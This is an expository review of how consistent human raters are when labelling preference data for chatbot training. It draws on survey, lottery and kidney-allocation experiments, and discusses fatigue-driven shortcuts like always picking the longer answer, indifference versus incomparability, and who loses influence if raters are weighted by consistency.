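Suppose a rater has 200 pairs of chatbot answers to compare. At first she weighs both answers in each pair, and 75% of the time she picks the one she favours. If she sees a pair again, she makes the same choice 0.75² + 0.25² = 62.5% of the time. After 100 pairs she gets tired and starts always picking the longer answer. From then on, she makes the same choice every time she sees a pair again.

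The rater chose the longer answer in all of her last 100 labels. If a developer fits a reward to those labels alone, the estimated reward gap between the longer and shorter answers grows without limit, as it does for any rater whose choices never vary. If the developer instead fixes the gap and fits her consistency parameter β, then β grows without limit. When she was weighing the options, the log-odds of her choices were only 1.1.

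Pooling her labels with other people's limits the damage but doesn't remove it. When she weighed the options, she contributed a net half-vote per pair to the answer she favoured (0.75 − 0.25). Now she contributes a full vote to the longer one, so her rule has twice the influence her judgment had.

If she had guessed when she got tired, her agreement with herself would have fallen to 50%. Inattention can therefore raise or lower a rater's consistency, depending on whether she follows an easy rule or guesses.

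Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, make a related criticism of β. A fixed β treats a rater's mistakes as random noise, but a bias pushes her the same way each time. They use an AI judge to estimate D, the probability that a rater's pick reflects a cognitive bias, and give that label its own β:

β = σ(k·(θ − D)).

The developer chooses k and θ. If k is 10 and θ is 0.5, a label with a 90% chance of being biased gets a β of 0.02, and one with a 10% chance gets 0.98. The judge assesses the rater's pick rather than the question, so one who avoids the bias on a misleading question keeps her weight. Horter and colleagues report that systems trained this way favoured biased answers less often. But they simulated the biased labels by marking the biased answer as preferred three times out of four. The method also works only for biases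 that the judge can recognise.

### Travellers who always take the cheapest route

Hess, Rose and Polak (2010), in *Non-trading, lexicographic and inconsistent behaviour in stated choice data*, looked for simple response patterns in the Danish survey of route choices. Of its 2,197 respondents, 349 (16%) always chose the cheaper route and 125 (6%) always chose the faster one. Only 24 always chose the route in the same position.

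They also checked whether people contradicted themselves. A respondent does so if she pays 60 kroner per hour saved in one choice but refuses to pay 40 in another. By this test, 54% were inconsistent. But someone who always takes the cheaper route never pays to save time, so she can't fail. Everyone who always chose by price or always by speed passed, compared with 32% of those who traded one against the other. Nearly half of the 1,019 consistent respondents had never made a trade-off.

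Selecting consistent respondents also lowered the estimated value of an hour of travel time, from 38 kroner in the full sample to 28. This is probably because people who always took the cheaper route made up 34% of the consistent group, about twice their share of the full sample. Among consistent respondents who made trade-offs, the estimate was 37 kroner.

Rouwendal and Blaeij, in *Inconsistent and Lexicographic Choices in Stated Preference Analysis*, likewise found that many of their consistent respondents showed such patterns. The inconsistent choices in their data appeared to be incidental mistakes.

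Someone who always takes the cheaper route may be weighing every pair with care rather than following a rule to save effort. Suppose the faster routes in a survey all cost at least $6 more per hour saved, and a respondent values an hour at $4. She will choose the cheaper route each time, however carefully she compares them. Hess, Rose and Polak give three possible reasons for never trading: a preference too strong for the survey's options to overcome, an easy rule that comes from boredom or confusion, and protest. For example, an opponent of road tolls might reject every toll road, however fast, in the hope of influencing policy. Analysts should include choices that reflect a strong preference and exclude those that come from an easy rule, but they generally can't tell which is which from the choices alone.

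Asking the same question twice doesn't help identify raters who follow an easy rule. In a 1994 survey in South Yorkshire, 296 people made 12 choices between a new tram and their usual transport, which was either car or bus. Two of the questions were exact repeats. On the first repeat, 14% of people changed their answer, and on the second, 5% did. But these rates include 103 people who chose the same form of transport every time and so never changed an answer. Among the other 193, the rates were 22% and 8%. The second rate may be lower because people remembered their earlier answer, which they had given three questions before.

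### More consistent, but no closer to expected value

People may also settle into simple rules through practice. In the first of two experiments by Spicer and colleagues, 155 people chose between the same 50 pairs of lotteries four times. In the second, 28 people chose between 75 pairs 12 times over three sessions in a week. These figures exclude participants who seemed to be choosing at random. Any two choices by the same person from the same pair matched 81% of the time in the first experiment and 76% in the second, and people became more consistent as they went on.

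In the first experiment, people chose the lottery with the higher average payoff less often as they practised, by about 1.7 percentage points per round. In the second there was no reliable change. If practice had simply reduced mistakes, one might expect an increase. Spicer and colleagues also fitted a utility curve to each person's choices, to allow for attitudes to risk, and found no reliable improvement by that measure either.

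People's choices did move towards simple safety rules. In the first experiment, they increasingly picked the lottery with the smaller chance of the lowest payoff, by about 2.2 points per round. In the second, they increasingly picked the lottery whose lowest payoff was higher, but only by about 0.3 points per round.

Spicer and colleagues acknowledge another explanation for this trend. Some people may have wanted to avoid bad outcomes all along and got better at it with practice. The fitted utility curves also matched people's choices better overall than any of the simple rules. Still, a company that sees a rater's consistency rise over a session can't assume that her judgments are getting better.

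### Do people get noisier as they tire?

Many researchers keep choice surveys short because of a 1994 study by Bradley and Daly, in which respondents' choices became noisier over a series of up to 16. Hess, Hensher and Daly (2012), in *Not bored yet*, review the later evidence, which is mixed. Phillips and colleagues found more noise in the second six of 12 choices than in the first six. Adamowicz and colleagues found no change over eight choices, and Holmes and Boyle found less noise in the fourth choice than in the first. In a study by Caussade and colleagues, noise fell over the first nine choices and then rose.

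In some earlier studies, everyone may have answered the questions in the same order. If the harder questions came last, noise would have risen even if nobody was tired. Hess, Hensher and Daly tested five surveys in which each person answered eight to 16 questions in their own shuffled order. None showed a steady rise in noise.

More recent surveys of similar length also show small effects. In *Modelling societal preferences for automated vehicle behaviour with ethical goal functions*, a model of people's choices was 70.1% accurate for early questions, 69.6% for middle ones and 69.1% for late ones. In *Balancing the rota*, which gave each nurse 12 choices, dislike of losing whole weekends off grew during the survey, while views on pay and night work stayed fairly stable. The nurses may have been clarifying their preferences, getting tired or answering strategically. The primer *Discrete choice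 experiments* cites some evidence that noise and dropout increase as surveys approach 20 or more choices, and adds that the first few answers can be noisy too.

But steady noise doesn't rule out satisficing, because an easy rule can make choices look precise. Hess, Hensher and Daly found that non-commuters in the Danish survey looked much less noisy in their first choice than in their second, but only because so many had first chosen the route on the left. Travel time had no detectable effect on that first choice. As the preference for the left faded, the estimated noise rose sharply. In a longer survey, average noise could stay flat if some tired people guessed while others adopted a rule. That probably didn't happen on a large scale in these five surveys, because position generally affected choices less as people went on.

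A 16-question survey is a limited guide to preference raters, who may compare hundreds of answers. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) looked for "autopilot", or giving the same label repeatedly without thinking, in three annotators who labelled the sentiment of texts in several batches. The average run of identical labels grew from about 1.4–1.5 to 1.7–1.9. The increase was steady for two of the annotators, and their long runs became more common in the same later batches in which agreement between annotators fell most steeply. This is weak evidence, because there were only three annotators and runs would also get longer if the later batches contained more texts of one kind. But it fits the idea that tired annotators can become more repetitive and less accurate at the same time.

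*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) proposes a way to audit preference data for effects like this. It raises the possibility that a rater's state while labelling could systematically distort her answers, and that the distortion could persist through the reward model into the trained system. If many tired raters fall back on the same rule, collecting more labels from them will not average out the distortion.

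### Length and layout in chatbot ratings

Length makes an easy rule because a rater can see which answer is longer without reading either. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) found that people rated chatbot answers 5.56 points higher when they were one standard deviation longer than average, after controlling for the prompt, the model and the answer's position. The same increase in lists and headings was associated with ratings 1.93 points higher, while for refusals or disclaimers it was associated with ratings 2.14 points lower.

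Length also mattered more when the prompt was longer and when the topic was controversial. This fits satisficing, since both probably make the answers harder to judge. But a long prompt may need a long answer, and a controversial topic may need one that covers several views. Adding the features that raters had not been asked about, such as length, to the model and position raised the share of variation in ratings explained only from 19.5% to 23.1%.

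When better answers are also longer, it is hard to tell whether a rater is judging quality or length. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), raters compared answers that the researchers had constructed to differ in quality. About 66% of the raters' advantage over chance was associated with length. But the better answers tended to be longer, so a rater who read everything would often have made the same choices as one who looked only at length.

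*Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) reports that length, sentiment and politeness each had limited influence on preferences, with preferred answers averaging 956 characters and rejected ones 940. If the two answers in a typical pair differed by 400 characters, raters could produce that 16-character gap by automatically choosing the longer answer in 4% of pairs and ignoring length in the rest. The share could be higher if other raters tended to prefer shorter answers. These averages can therefore rule out nearly everyone following a length rule, but a minority could still be following one perfectly.

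A rater could also paste both answers into a chatbot and submit its choice. Her labels would then be about as consistent as the chatbot's, whatever she preferred.

### Checks that break the rule

A developer can look for easy rules by changing what the rule depends on without changing the substance of the comparison. The table shows results for five imaginary raters. The first four columns of figures give the share of repeated pairs on which a rater chooses the same answer both times. The last column gives how often she picks the better answer when it is clearly better but shorter. The better answer appears on the left in half of these pairs.

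| Rater | Exact repeat | Repeat with order swapped | Repeat of a length-matched pair | Repeat reworded so the other answer is longer | Picks a clearly better but shorter answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighs the options | 62.5% | 62.5% | 62.5% | 62.5% | Nearly always |
| Guesses | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Always picks the left answer | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Always picks the longer answer | 100% | 100% | 50% | 0% | Never |
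| Copies her earlier answer from memory | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | Nearly always |

The table assumes that the first rater does not value length for its own sake, that the fourth guesses when the lengths are equal, and that the last recognises every repeat. In practice, she may not recognise some reworded pairs, which would lower her score.

Exact repeats are the least useful check because the careful rater scores only slightly better than the guesser, and every rater who uses a shortcut scores perfectly. A large change in a rater's score from one kind of repeat to another is more informative than a low score. Swapping the order of the answers exposes a position rule, and matching or reversing their lengths exposes a length rule. A rater who always picks the answer with more bullet points, or the one that sounds more confident, would pass these checks until someone varied the layout or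 tone.

Pairs with one clearly better option are good for catching people who guess. *Exploring the importance of controlling heteroskedasticity and heterogeneity in health valuation* reports that people who failed such a question in a Dutch health survey were more likely to belong to a group with noisier choices. But these pairs don't catch people who follow a rule that happens to favour the better option. Spicer and colleagues used pairs in which one lottery dominated the other, and excluded 11 of their original 166 participants for making too many mistakes. A dominant lottery is never more likely to pay the lowest amount, so someone following the safety rule from that experiment would have had no trouble with these pairs. Similarly, if the better of two chatbot answers is also the longer one, the pair won't catch a rater who always picks the longer answer.

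A rater who relies on a chatbot would probably pass most of these checks. Swapping the order of the answers might reveal the chatbot's use, because AI judges can also favour one position. Horter and colleagues had one of their judges assess each pair in both orders for this reason. Records of how raters read could help too. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) records the path a rater takes through the prompt and the two answers, and estimates which words she looks at. If she never looks at one of the answers, she can't have weighed it against the other.

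A rater who values detail may fail a length check because of a real preference, since rewording the answers changes something she cares about. To distinguish her from someone following a rule, the developer can make the longer answer much worse, for example by adding a dangerous error. A rater who weighs detail against accuracy should switch to the shorter answer. Without such a test, removing everyone who seems to follow a rule would also remove some people with strong preferences. Hess, Rose and Polak warn that this can bias estimates of what the whole group wants.

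A few pairs of this kind are enough, because a careful rater who slips on 5% of them would get three in a row wrong only once in 8,000 times, while someone who always picks the longer answer would get every one wrong. When the pairs appear matters more than how many there are, because raters may start carefully and adopt a rule later. The rater who switched after 100 pairs would pass every such check in the first half of her session. Her answers would always match on a pair she saw twice in the second half, but only about half the time on a pair she saw once in each half, provided that the answers she prefers when reading carefully are no more likely to be long than short.

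## A Dutch household panel: which people choose consistently

After screening out raters who follow an easy rule, a developer would still find some people more consistent than others. If consistency is a lasting trait, a system that gives more weight to consistent raters will favour the kinds of people who have it. Economists have studied which people choose consistently, using a score that doesn't require asking anyone the same question twice.

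### Scoring choices against any stable preference

*Who Is (More) Rational?* (Choi, Kariv and colleagues, 2014) reports an experiment with 1,182 adults from an online panel designed to represent the Dutch-speaking population of the Netherlands. In each of 25 rounds, a participant divided points between a blue account and a red one. A line on a graph showed the possible divisions, and its slope set how many red points she had to give up for each extra blue one. The computer then picked one of the two accounts at random, and only the points in that account counted. Participants were paid for one round, also chosen at random, at 25 euro cents per point.

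Suppose one line runs from 100 blue points to 50 red points, and another from 50 blue to 100 red. On the first line, a participant chooses 20 blue and 40 red. On the second, she chooses 40 blue and 20 red. But on the first line she could have had 50 blue and 25 red, which is more of both colours than her second choice. By turning that down, she showed she prefers 20 blue and 40 red to 40 blue and 20 red. On the second line she showed the opposite preference, because she turned down 25 blue and 50 red, which is more of both colours than her first choice. If she always wants more points, no stable preference can explain both choices.

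The score, which economists call the critical cost efficiency index, measures how serious such contradictions are. If both budgets were 20% smaller, she could only just have afforded the other choice on each line, and the contradiction would disappear, so her score is 0.80. With 25 choices, the score is the largest fraction that, applied to every budget, leaves no contradictions, including longer ones such as preferring a to b, b to c and c to a. A score of 1 means that some stable preference fits all her choices.

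Participants averaged 0.881, and 23% never contradicted themselves. As Choi and colleagues report in their appendix, simulated participants who chose at random averaged 0.659.

A participant who puts every point in the blue account also scores 1, because her choices fit a preference for blue points alone. But this is a poor way to choose, since on the second line it gives her an even chance of 50 points or nothing when she could have had an even chance of 100 or nothing. Only 29 participants chose almost entirely in this way. To detect this pattern, Choi and colleagues also calculated a stricter score, which adds a mirror image of each choice with the colours swapped. Both accounts are equally likely to pay, so swapping the colours should make no difference. Someone who always picks blue no longer scores 1, because her choices contradict the mirrored ones. The average on the stricter score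 was 0.733.

### Which groups would gain weight

The 2013 working-paper version compares social groups while holding their other recorded characteristics constant. The table shows some of the gaps in percentage points, and asterisks mark those that are statistically distinguishable from zero.

| Comparison | Gap in score | Gap in stricter score |
|---|---|---|
| Women compared with men | −2.4* | −1.1 |
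| Aged 65 or over compared with under 35 | −5.1* | −8.1* |
| High education compared with low | +2.6* | +6.0* |
| Household income of €5,000 or more a month compared with under €2,500 | +3.3* | +1.7 |

These are differences between averages, and the groups overlap a great deal. All the recorded characteristics together explained only about 7% of the variation in the main score. With the stricter score, the education gap is more than twice as large, but the gaps for sex and income could be due to chance.

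How much influence would shift depends on how a developer turned scores into weights. If two groups averaged 0.90 and 0.85, about the gap between the youngest and oldest participants, using the score itself as the weight would give the higher-scoring group 6% more influence per person. If the developer first subtracted 0.659, so that someone choosing at random would have an average weight of zero, that group would have 26% more influence per person.

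Older people were also more likely to quit before they had a consistency score. Of the 190 people who logged in but didn't finish the experiment, 46% were 65 or over, compared with 20% of those who finished. A developer who used only completed sessions would have excluded many older raters before calculating any weights.

Nothing in the experiment suggests that the higher-scoring groups cared more. Everyone played for the same sums, up to €25, which probably mattered more to people in poorer households. If stakes were the main reason for differences in consistency, those people should have scored higher, but they scored lower. Some other difference between richer and poorer participants could have hidden an effect of stakes. Still, a developer who used these scores to measure how much people cared would conclude that the money mattered most to those with the highest incomes.

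### Does the score measure good decisions?

Choi and colleagues interpret the score as a measure of decision-making quality. *A Stress-Test of Economic Rationality* (Nitsch, 2021) gives the classic argument for why contradictory choices are costly. Someone who will pay to swap a for b, and then pay again to swap b for a, can lose all their money without gaining anything.

To find out whether the score reflects ability outside the experiment, Choi and colleagues compared it with household wealth, which depends on many decisions made over years. They used the score of whoever managed each household's finances. In their main analysis of 517 households, those whose financial manager scored one standard deviation higher had 18% more wealth on average, after accounting for income, education, age, occupation and family structure. The estimate changed little when they also accounted for past income,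 attitudes to risk, conscientiousness or expected lifespan. Higher scorers were also more likely to own their homes, which Dutch tax rules strongly favour.

This is reasonable evidence that the score measures something useful, although the estimate is imprecise. The experiment also can't establish causation, since managing more money may give people practice at this kind of choice. The score correlated only weakly (0.19) with a short reasoning test that includes the bat-and-ball question, so it isn't simply a measure of that sort of reasoning.

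If the score measures decision-making ability, and that ability carries over to the task, this would support giving high scorers more weight under the estimation aim. A test of accuracy on the task itself would be a better basis for weights, but the score might help if the developer had no known answers to check against.

The argument fails under the welfare aim, because a person who chooses badly has as much interest in the result as one who chooses well. Her answers may be a poor guide to what she wants, but the developer can ask her more questions, or clearer ones, and then count her equally. Choi and colleagues similarly suggest that if people differ in decision-making ability, governments may do a lot of good by helping them choose better while leaving them free to choose.

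### The same people, tested again

Weighting individual raters also requires a score that distinguishes between them. Nitsch, Lüpken and colleagues (2022), in *On the reliability of individual economic rationality measurements*, measured the reliability of such scores in eight datasets with more than 1,600 participants in total. Reliability here is the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between people. By the standard they used, reliability below 0.5 is poor, 0.5 to 0.75 is moderate, and good requires at least 0.75.

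In the Dutch data, the reliability between two halves of the test was 0.50. In a new experiment, 97 people divided money between themselves and their best friend, then did so again about five months later. The reliability between the two occasions was 0.51, even with 80 choices on each. How the choices were displayed also affected what people chose. When the same people made this kind of decision using a graph, a slider and a list of options, the reliability across the three displays was between 0.07 and 0.41.

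A reliability of 0.51 is too low for ranking raters. If scores followed a bell curve, two people picked at random would swap order on a second test about one time in three. Real scores bunch near the top, so that figure is only a rough guide.

Reliability can be low because each measurement is noisy or because people differ little. Nitsch and colleagues tentatively favour the second explanation. Letting participants revise some of their choices made them no more consistent and the scores no more reliable. In tests with at least 20 choices, one person's scores typically varied by about 15% of their average, which Nitsch and colleagues consider small, but this is larger than any gap between social groups in the Dutch table. The group's average score predicted a person's next score about twice as well as her own earlier score did.

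If raters are this similar, weighting them by consistency would achieve little even with a perfect measure. Longer tests may not help much either, because people tire. In one of the experiments, the number of people who felt very fatigued rose from 10 to 29 out of 148 between the first round of tasks and the second.

These findings are compatible with the group gaps in the Dutch panel, because luck largely cancels out in an average over hundreds of people. If a developer weighted raters by the score, each rater's weight would partly reflect luck, but across thousands of raters the weighting would still shift influence away from older and less educated people.

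Some related traits may be more stable than they look. In *Behavioral Biases are Temporally Stable*, Stango and Zinman measured 25 behavioural biases in a nationally representative sample twice, three years apart. People's rankings were moderately stable, and much more so once the analysis allowed for measurement error. This is encouraging for researchers who study groups, but a developer setting one rater's weight has only that rater's noisy score.

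### Consistent at one thing

Even a reliable score might not carry over from one kind of choice to another. In *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 1,055 customers of a Chinese supermarket chain 22 choices like those in the Dutch experiment. They then applied the same score to each customer's purchases of meat and vegetables over 24 months. The two scores were uncorrelated. Among another 302 customers, scores on experimental tasks about risk, sharing and food were moderately correlated.

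Chen and colleagues suggest that consistency may be a set of skills rather than one general ability. They also found that purchases varied with the season, the time of day and discounts, so some shoppers may look inconsistent only because their tastes change during the year. Either way, a rater's consistency when comparing computer code is weak evidence of how carefully she would compare condolence letters.

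### Experts: telling cases apart

One such skill is expertise in a particular subject. In 2003, the psychologists Weiss and Shanteau proposed an index of expertise for tasks where nobody knows the right answers:

index = discrimination between cases / inconsistency on repeated cases.

An expert should give different responses to different cases and similar responses when the same case is repeated. Suppose three raters each score three chatbot answers twice, on a scale from 0 to 10. A rater's inconsistency is the variance of their two scores for the same answer, averaged over the three answers. Their discrimination is the variance of the three answers' average scores, multiplied by two because each answer is scored twice.

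| Rater | Best answer | Middling answer | Worst answer | Discrimination | Inconsistency | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judges quality | 8, 9 | 5, 6 | 2, 3 | 18 | 0.5 | 36 |
| Scores everything alike | 5, 6 | 5, 6 | 5, 6 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Judges length (the worst answer is the longest) | 2, 3 | 5, 6 | 8, 9 | 18 | 0.5 | 36 |

All three raters are equally self-consistent. The second scores low on the index because he or she barely distinguishes between the answers, but the third scores the same as the first even though she ranks the answers in the wrong order. Expertise therefore requires both consistency and a high score on the index, but neither is sufficient.

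The index does give some information about accuracy. In tests on tasks with known answers, rankings by the index correlated with rankings by accuracy at 0.46 among 20 students doing mental arithmetic and at 0.68 among 12 golfers putting at a target. For the golfers, closeness to the group's average shot correlated more strongly with accuracy, at 0.89. Agreement with a group can be a good guide to accuracy when most of its members are competent.

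Under the welfare aim, the second rater's low index may not mean she rated badly. She might like all three answers about equally, in which case her scores accurately reflect her preferences.

Expertise could make a rater more or less consistent. A doctor may find a choice easy because she notices a dangerous dose that a lay rater misses, but she may also notice a different flaw in each answer and find it harder to choose. To measure the overall effect, researchers would need to have experts and lay people rate the same answers twice.

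Recent studies of AI systems include parts of such a test. *CQA-Eval* (2025) measures how often expert raters of clinical answers repeat their own ratings. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) shows its raters some pairs of AI responses again after a long delay, with the order reversed, but does not compare experts with lay people. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) compares experts with crowd workers, but it measures agreement between raters rather than repeated ratings. Its three experts disagreed often enough, and with good enough reason, that the study does not treat their ratings as the truth.

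### People who find it hard to decide

Indecisiveness is difficulty making decisions of any kind. Psychologists usually measure it with a questionnaire that asks people how much they agree with statements such as "I find it easy to make decisions." One might expect indecisive people to have weaker or vaguer preferences, and so to choose less consistently.

The evidence that indecisive people have vaguer preferences is weak. In a series of experiments, people rated faces or chocolate bars, in some cases knowing that they would receive a bar they had rated highly. Those who described themselves as indecisive distinguished between the options as sharply as everyone else, and they were not reliably slower. But participants rated simple, familiar things and did not repeat their ratings, so the experiments can't rule out a link between indecisiveness and self-consistency on harder comparisons.

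Indecisiveness may have more to do with worry about choosing wrongly. *Intolerance of uncertainty causally affects indecisiveness* reports that difficulty tolerating uncertainty affects how indecisive people are. Participants thought about an important decision in their own lives and also chose between four lotteries, such as a 40% chance of £4 or a 10% chance of £16, all worth about £1.60 on average. Because no lottery was better on average, a participant could find the choice difficult without being bad at judging value.

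A rater who hesitates between two medical answers may be worried about what would happen if someone followed the wrong one. If that worry also makes her choose differently when she sees the pair again, weighting raters by consistency would reduce her influence because she cared about the outcome.

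## Kidney allocation and other hard choices: indifference, incomparability and ambivalence

A person deciding which of two patients should get a kidney may waver because she takes both lives seriously. Researchers have used this decision to study changes in people's answers, partly because computer systems already help to allocate kidneys and some designers want the systems to reflect people's moral views.

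### The same patients, up to twenty times

In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people to choose between fictional patients in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Their larger study analysed 52 people. Each session had 60 pairs of patients, described by their expected years of life gained, elderly dependents, time on the waiting list, working hours after the transplant, and weight. Six pairs appeared twice in every session, with the order of the patients and their details shuffled.

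Participants gave their usual answer at least 99% of the time on three easy pairs and 86–88% of the time on three controversial ones. In one controversial pair, the first patient would gain 10 years of life, had one dependent and had waited five years. The second would gain 20 years, had no dependents and had waited three years. People disagreed with one another far more than with themselves, since the answers split 53% to 47% between the two patients but the average participant gave their usual answer 86% of the time. Given how much participants varied in their consistency, two answers by the same person to this pair would match about 81% of the time.

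Few of the changes were accidental clicks. Participants had to confirm each choice in a window, and they went back in fewer than 2% of the repeated trials. They were also slower when they departed from their usual answer, averaging 13.7 seconds on the pair just described, compared with 9.1 seconds otherwise. The amount of information doesn't explain the changes either, since one of the easy pairs also differed in all five respects.

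Close calls are a better explanation. Boerstler and colleagues used each person's choices to estimate how much weight they gave each detail, then used those weights to score the patients. On the controversial pairs, people chose more consistently when their scores for the two patients were further apart, with a correlation of 0.43. Some of this correlation is built in, because the weights were estimated partly from choices on the repeated pairs.

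*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) avoided that problem by estimating the weights from other pairs. Its 404 participants completed three to five sessions, choosing between patients who differed in up to eight respects. On average, people changed their answer 6–20% of the time, depending on the pair, and more often when their fitted weights gave the two patients similar scores. This measure of closeness has its own weakness, because noisy answers shrink the fitted weights and make every pair look close.

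Keswani and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each session to see whether the weight a person gave each detail changed. The 147 people whose answers and weights were both steady came to rely more on whichever detail mattered most to them. They may have been working out what they valued, or getting tired and simplifying. The 153 people whose answers and weights were both unsteady kept using many details but changed how much each one counted. Models trained on individual people's choices were wrong 16 percentage points more often for this group than for the steady one.

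Shifting weights don't prove that someone's values changed, because fitting a model to 60 noisy answers gives different weights each time. Boerstler and colleagues found that models fitted to different sessions agreed on only about 89% of pairs for a simulated participant who always followed the same rule, and on 80–83% for real participants. The lower agreement for real participants leaves some variation to explain, but Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone can't show why a particular person changed.

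### What people said while choosing

In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2025), 20 people in the United States each talked through three pairs of patients. In one pair, the first patient had a dependent and would gain 10 years of life, while the second had no dependents and would gain 20. One participant chose the first patient and added, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision."

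Other participants used a single fact to decide when they were torn. One described being "in a spot of indecisiveness" and decided by the years of life gained. Another felt that the positives and negatives cancelled out, and chose whoever had waited longest. If each used the same tie-breaker every time, they would look perfectly consistent on a choice they found very hard.

Four of the 20 participants changed their opinions as they talked. One first dismissed working hours as irrelevant, then began treating them as a sign of the patient's quality of life. Six expressed uncertainty about their decisions, and some participants wanted more information about the patients. Someone who makes different assumptions about the missing information on different days may give different answers even if her values haven't changed.

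*Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (Flanigan and Si, 2026) re-examines the interview transcripts for signs of indecision, such as hedging, going back and forth, or discomfort with choosing, and finds at least one in 18 of the 20 interviews. This definition is broad, since people also hedge out of politeness, but the result suggests that a forced choice often hides some hesitation.

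### Three states behind a changed answer

Leaving aside noise and people who had no opinion until someone asked, a person may waver for any of three reasons.

| State | Example | If one option gets slightly better |
|---|---|---|
| Indifference | The two patients have the same prospects and needs | She picks the improved option |
| Incomparability | One patient would live longer and the other has a child, and she can find no common measure | She may still go either way |
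| Ambivalence | She feels strongly about both the extra years and the child | It depends on whether she can weigh the two reasons against each other |

Indifference and incomparability describe how two options compare overall, while ambivalence describes the reasons on each side. An ambivalent person may therefore be indifferent, if her strong reasons balance exactly, or she may find the options incomparable. She may also clearly prefer one option but regret having to act on that preference.

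### Sweetening one option

Philosophers distinguish indifference from incomparability with the small-improvement test. Suppose someone thinks that neither x nor y is better than the other, and let x+ be a slightly improved version of x. If x and y are equally good, x+ must be better than y, since it is better than something exactly as good as y. So if x+ is not better than y, x and y are not equally good.

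Joseph Raz, in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), treats this pattern as the mark of incommensurable options. Ruth Chang, in *The Possibility of Parity* (2002), uses similar cases to argue that such options can still be compared. She says they are "on a par", a fourth relation in addition to better, worse and equal. Both views fit the broad definition of incomparability used here, since neither option is better and they are not equal.

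*Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (Cailloux and Destercke, 2017) describes a decision rule that can leave two options incomparable. One option beats another if it is at least as good on two of three criteria, unless it is worse by 2 points or more on any of them. Suppose a rater applies this rule to two chatbot answers, scored for accuracy, clarity and safety. Answer x scores 0, 0 and 2, and answer y scores 1, 1 and 0. Answer x doesn't beat y because it is ahead only on safety, and y doesn't beat x because it is 2 points behind on safety. Raising y's accuracy to 1.5 doesn't change either result, so the answers remain incomparable even though y has improved.

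With real people, noise complicates the test. If the improvement is so small that a rater picks x+ over x only 55% of the time, even someone indifferent between x and y should pick x+ over y only about 55% of the time. The test therefore needs an improvement that the rater reliably notices. Suppose she picks x+ over x 95% of the time and is evenly split between x and y. The Bradley–Terry model adds the log-odds of these two choices, so it predicts that she will pick x+ over y 95% of the time. If she does so only 55% of the time, the model doesn't fit her choices.

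That result still wouldn't prove the options are incomparable. Comparing x+ with y involves a tradeoff, unlike comparing x+ with x, so Shubatt and Yang's measure predicts the same pattern for a person who has a complete ranking but struggles to work it out.

Such a person might settle on an answer if she had longer to think. The economist Amartya Sen called this tentative incompleteness, as opposed to assertive incompleteness, in which someone concludes that two options cannot be ranked.

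A rater can also give the same answer every time without having a settled preference. Cailloux and Destercke cite a study in which people compared two clean-up programmes for a polluted beach, a full one for $750,000 a year and a partial one for $250,000. When 104 people chose directly, 48% picked the full clean-up. Another 170 people named the cost that would make the two programmes equally attractive, and only 12% of their answers implied a preference for the full clean-up. If the same person would answer these two questions in opposite ways, repeating either question won't reveal the conflict.

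### Can choices reveal the difference?

Eliaz and Ok (2006), in *Indifference or Indecisiveness?*, show how a rater's choices alone could distinguish indifference from indecisiveness. If she is indifferent between two options, they are interchangeable, so they must compare in the same way with every other option. Suppose she is willing to choose either x or y, and always picks x over a slightly worse version, x−. If she is indifferent between x and y, she should also always pick y over x−. If she is sometimes willing to choose x− over y, then x and y are not interchangeable, and she is indecisive between them.

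Cettolin and Riedl (2019), in *Revealed Preferences under Uncertainty*, ran a version of this test. People chose between a bet with known odds and one with unknown odds, or left the decision to chance. The known odds improved from one question to the next, so someone with a complete ranking should have been indifferent at most once. Many people left the decision to chance several times. Incomparability would explain this, but so would a liking for randomization, which leads some people to vary their lottery choices on purpose.

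Nielsen and Rigotti (2022), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, let people say directly that they could not rank two gambles. About 40% did so at least once, though not often. People contradicted themselves more when they were forced to choose. Dohmen and Gerasimou (2024), in *Learning to Maximize (Expected) Utility*, note that two other studies also found choices more consistent when people could decline to choose. This may be partly because people skip the pairs on which they would have been inconsistent. A company that lets raters skip pairs should therefore expect more consistent labels, even if the raters' judgment has not improved.

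Another approach is to charge people for delaying a choice. An indifferent person has no reason to pay, since the options are equally good to them. In Dohmen and Gerasimou's experiment, 308 people in Britain and Germany chose from each of 15 sets of lotteries five times. They could put off a decision, but if the computer later drew that decision to determine their payment, they had to choose then and lost 50 pence or cents.

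People delayed only about 2% of their decisions. For the pair with the most awkward probabilities, the rate was 12%, and 20 people delayed that choice all five times. When the same two lotteries were offered without an added one-half chance of winning nothing, people delayed only 4% of the time. If they had delayed simply because they found the prizes incomparable, the two rates should have been similar. The awkward numbers and lower expected winnings probably led some of them to delay.

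The same experiment tests how far indifference alone can explain changed answers. If a person chose different lotteries from the same set on different occasions, Dohmen and Gerasimou treated her as indifferent between them. They then checked whether one stable ranking, with ties allowed, fitted all 75 of her choices. They needed this check because, as Davidson and Marschak warned, anyone who treats every inconsistency as indifference will find it everywhere. A person fails the check if, for example, she alternates between two lotteries when they are the only options but always picks the same one of them from a larger set.

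A stable ranking fitted the choices of 80 people, or 26% of the total. The ranking had no ties for 34 of them and included ties for the other 46. Indifference therefore fully accounts for the behaviour of 46 of the 274 people whose choices didn't fit a ranking without ties, or about one in six. It may partly explain many others, since one slip in 75 choices could be enough to stop someone's choices from fitting a stable ranking. But people also became more consistent. The share whose choices within a single round fitted a ranking without ties rose from 34% in the first round to 57.5% in the last. Some of the early changes probably came from people who were still working out what they preferred.

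### Strong feelings on both sides

Psychologists who study attitudes measure ambivalence by asking about the two sides separately. A person might rate how positive her feelings about a proposal are, ignoring the negative ones, and then do the reverse. If P and N are her two ratings, a formula that Thompson, Zanna and Griffin proposed in 1995 gives

ambivalence = (P + N)/2 − |P − N|.

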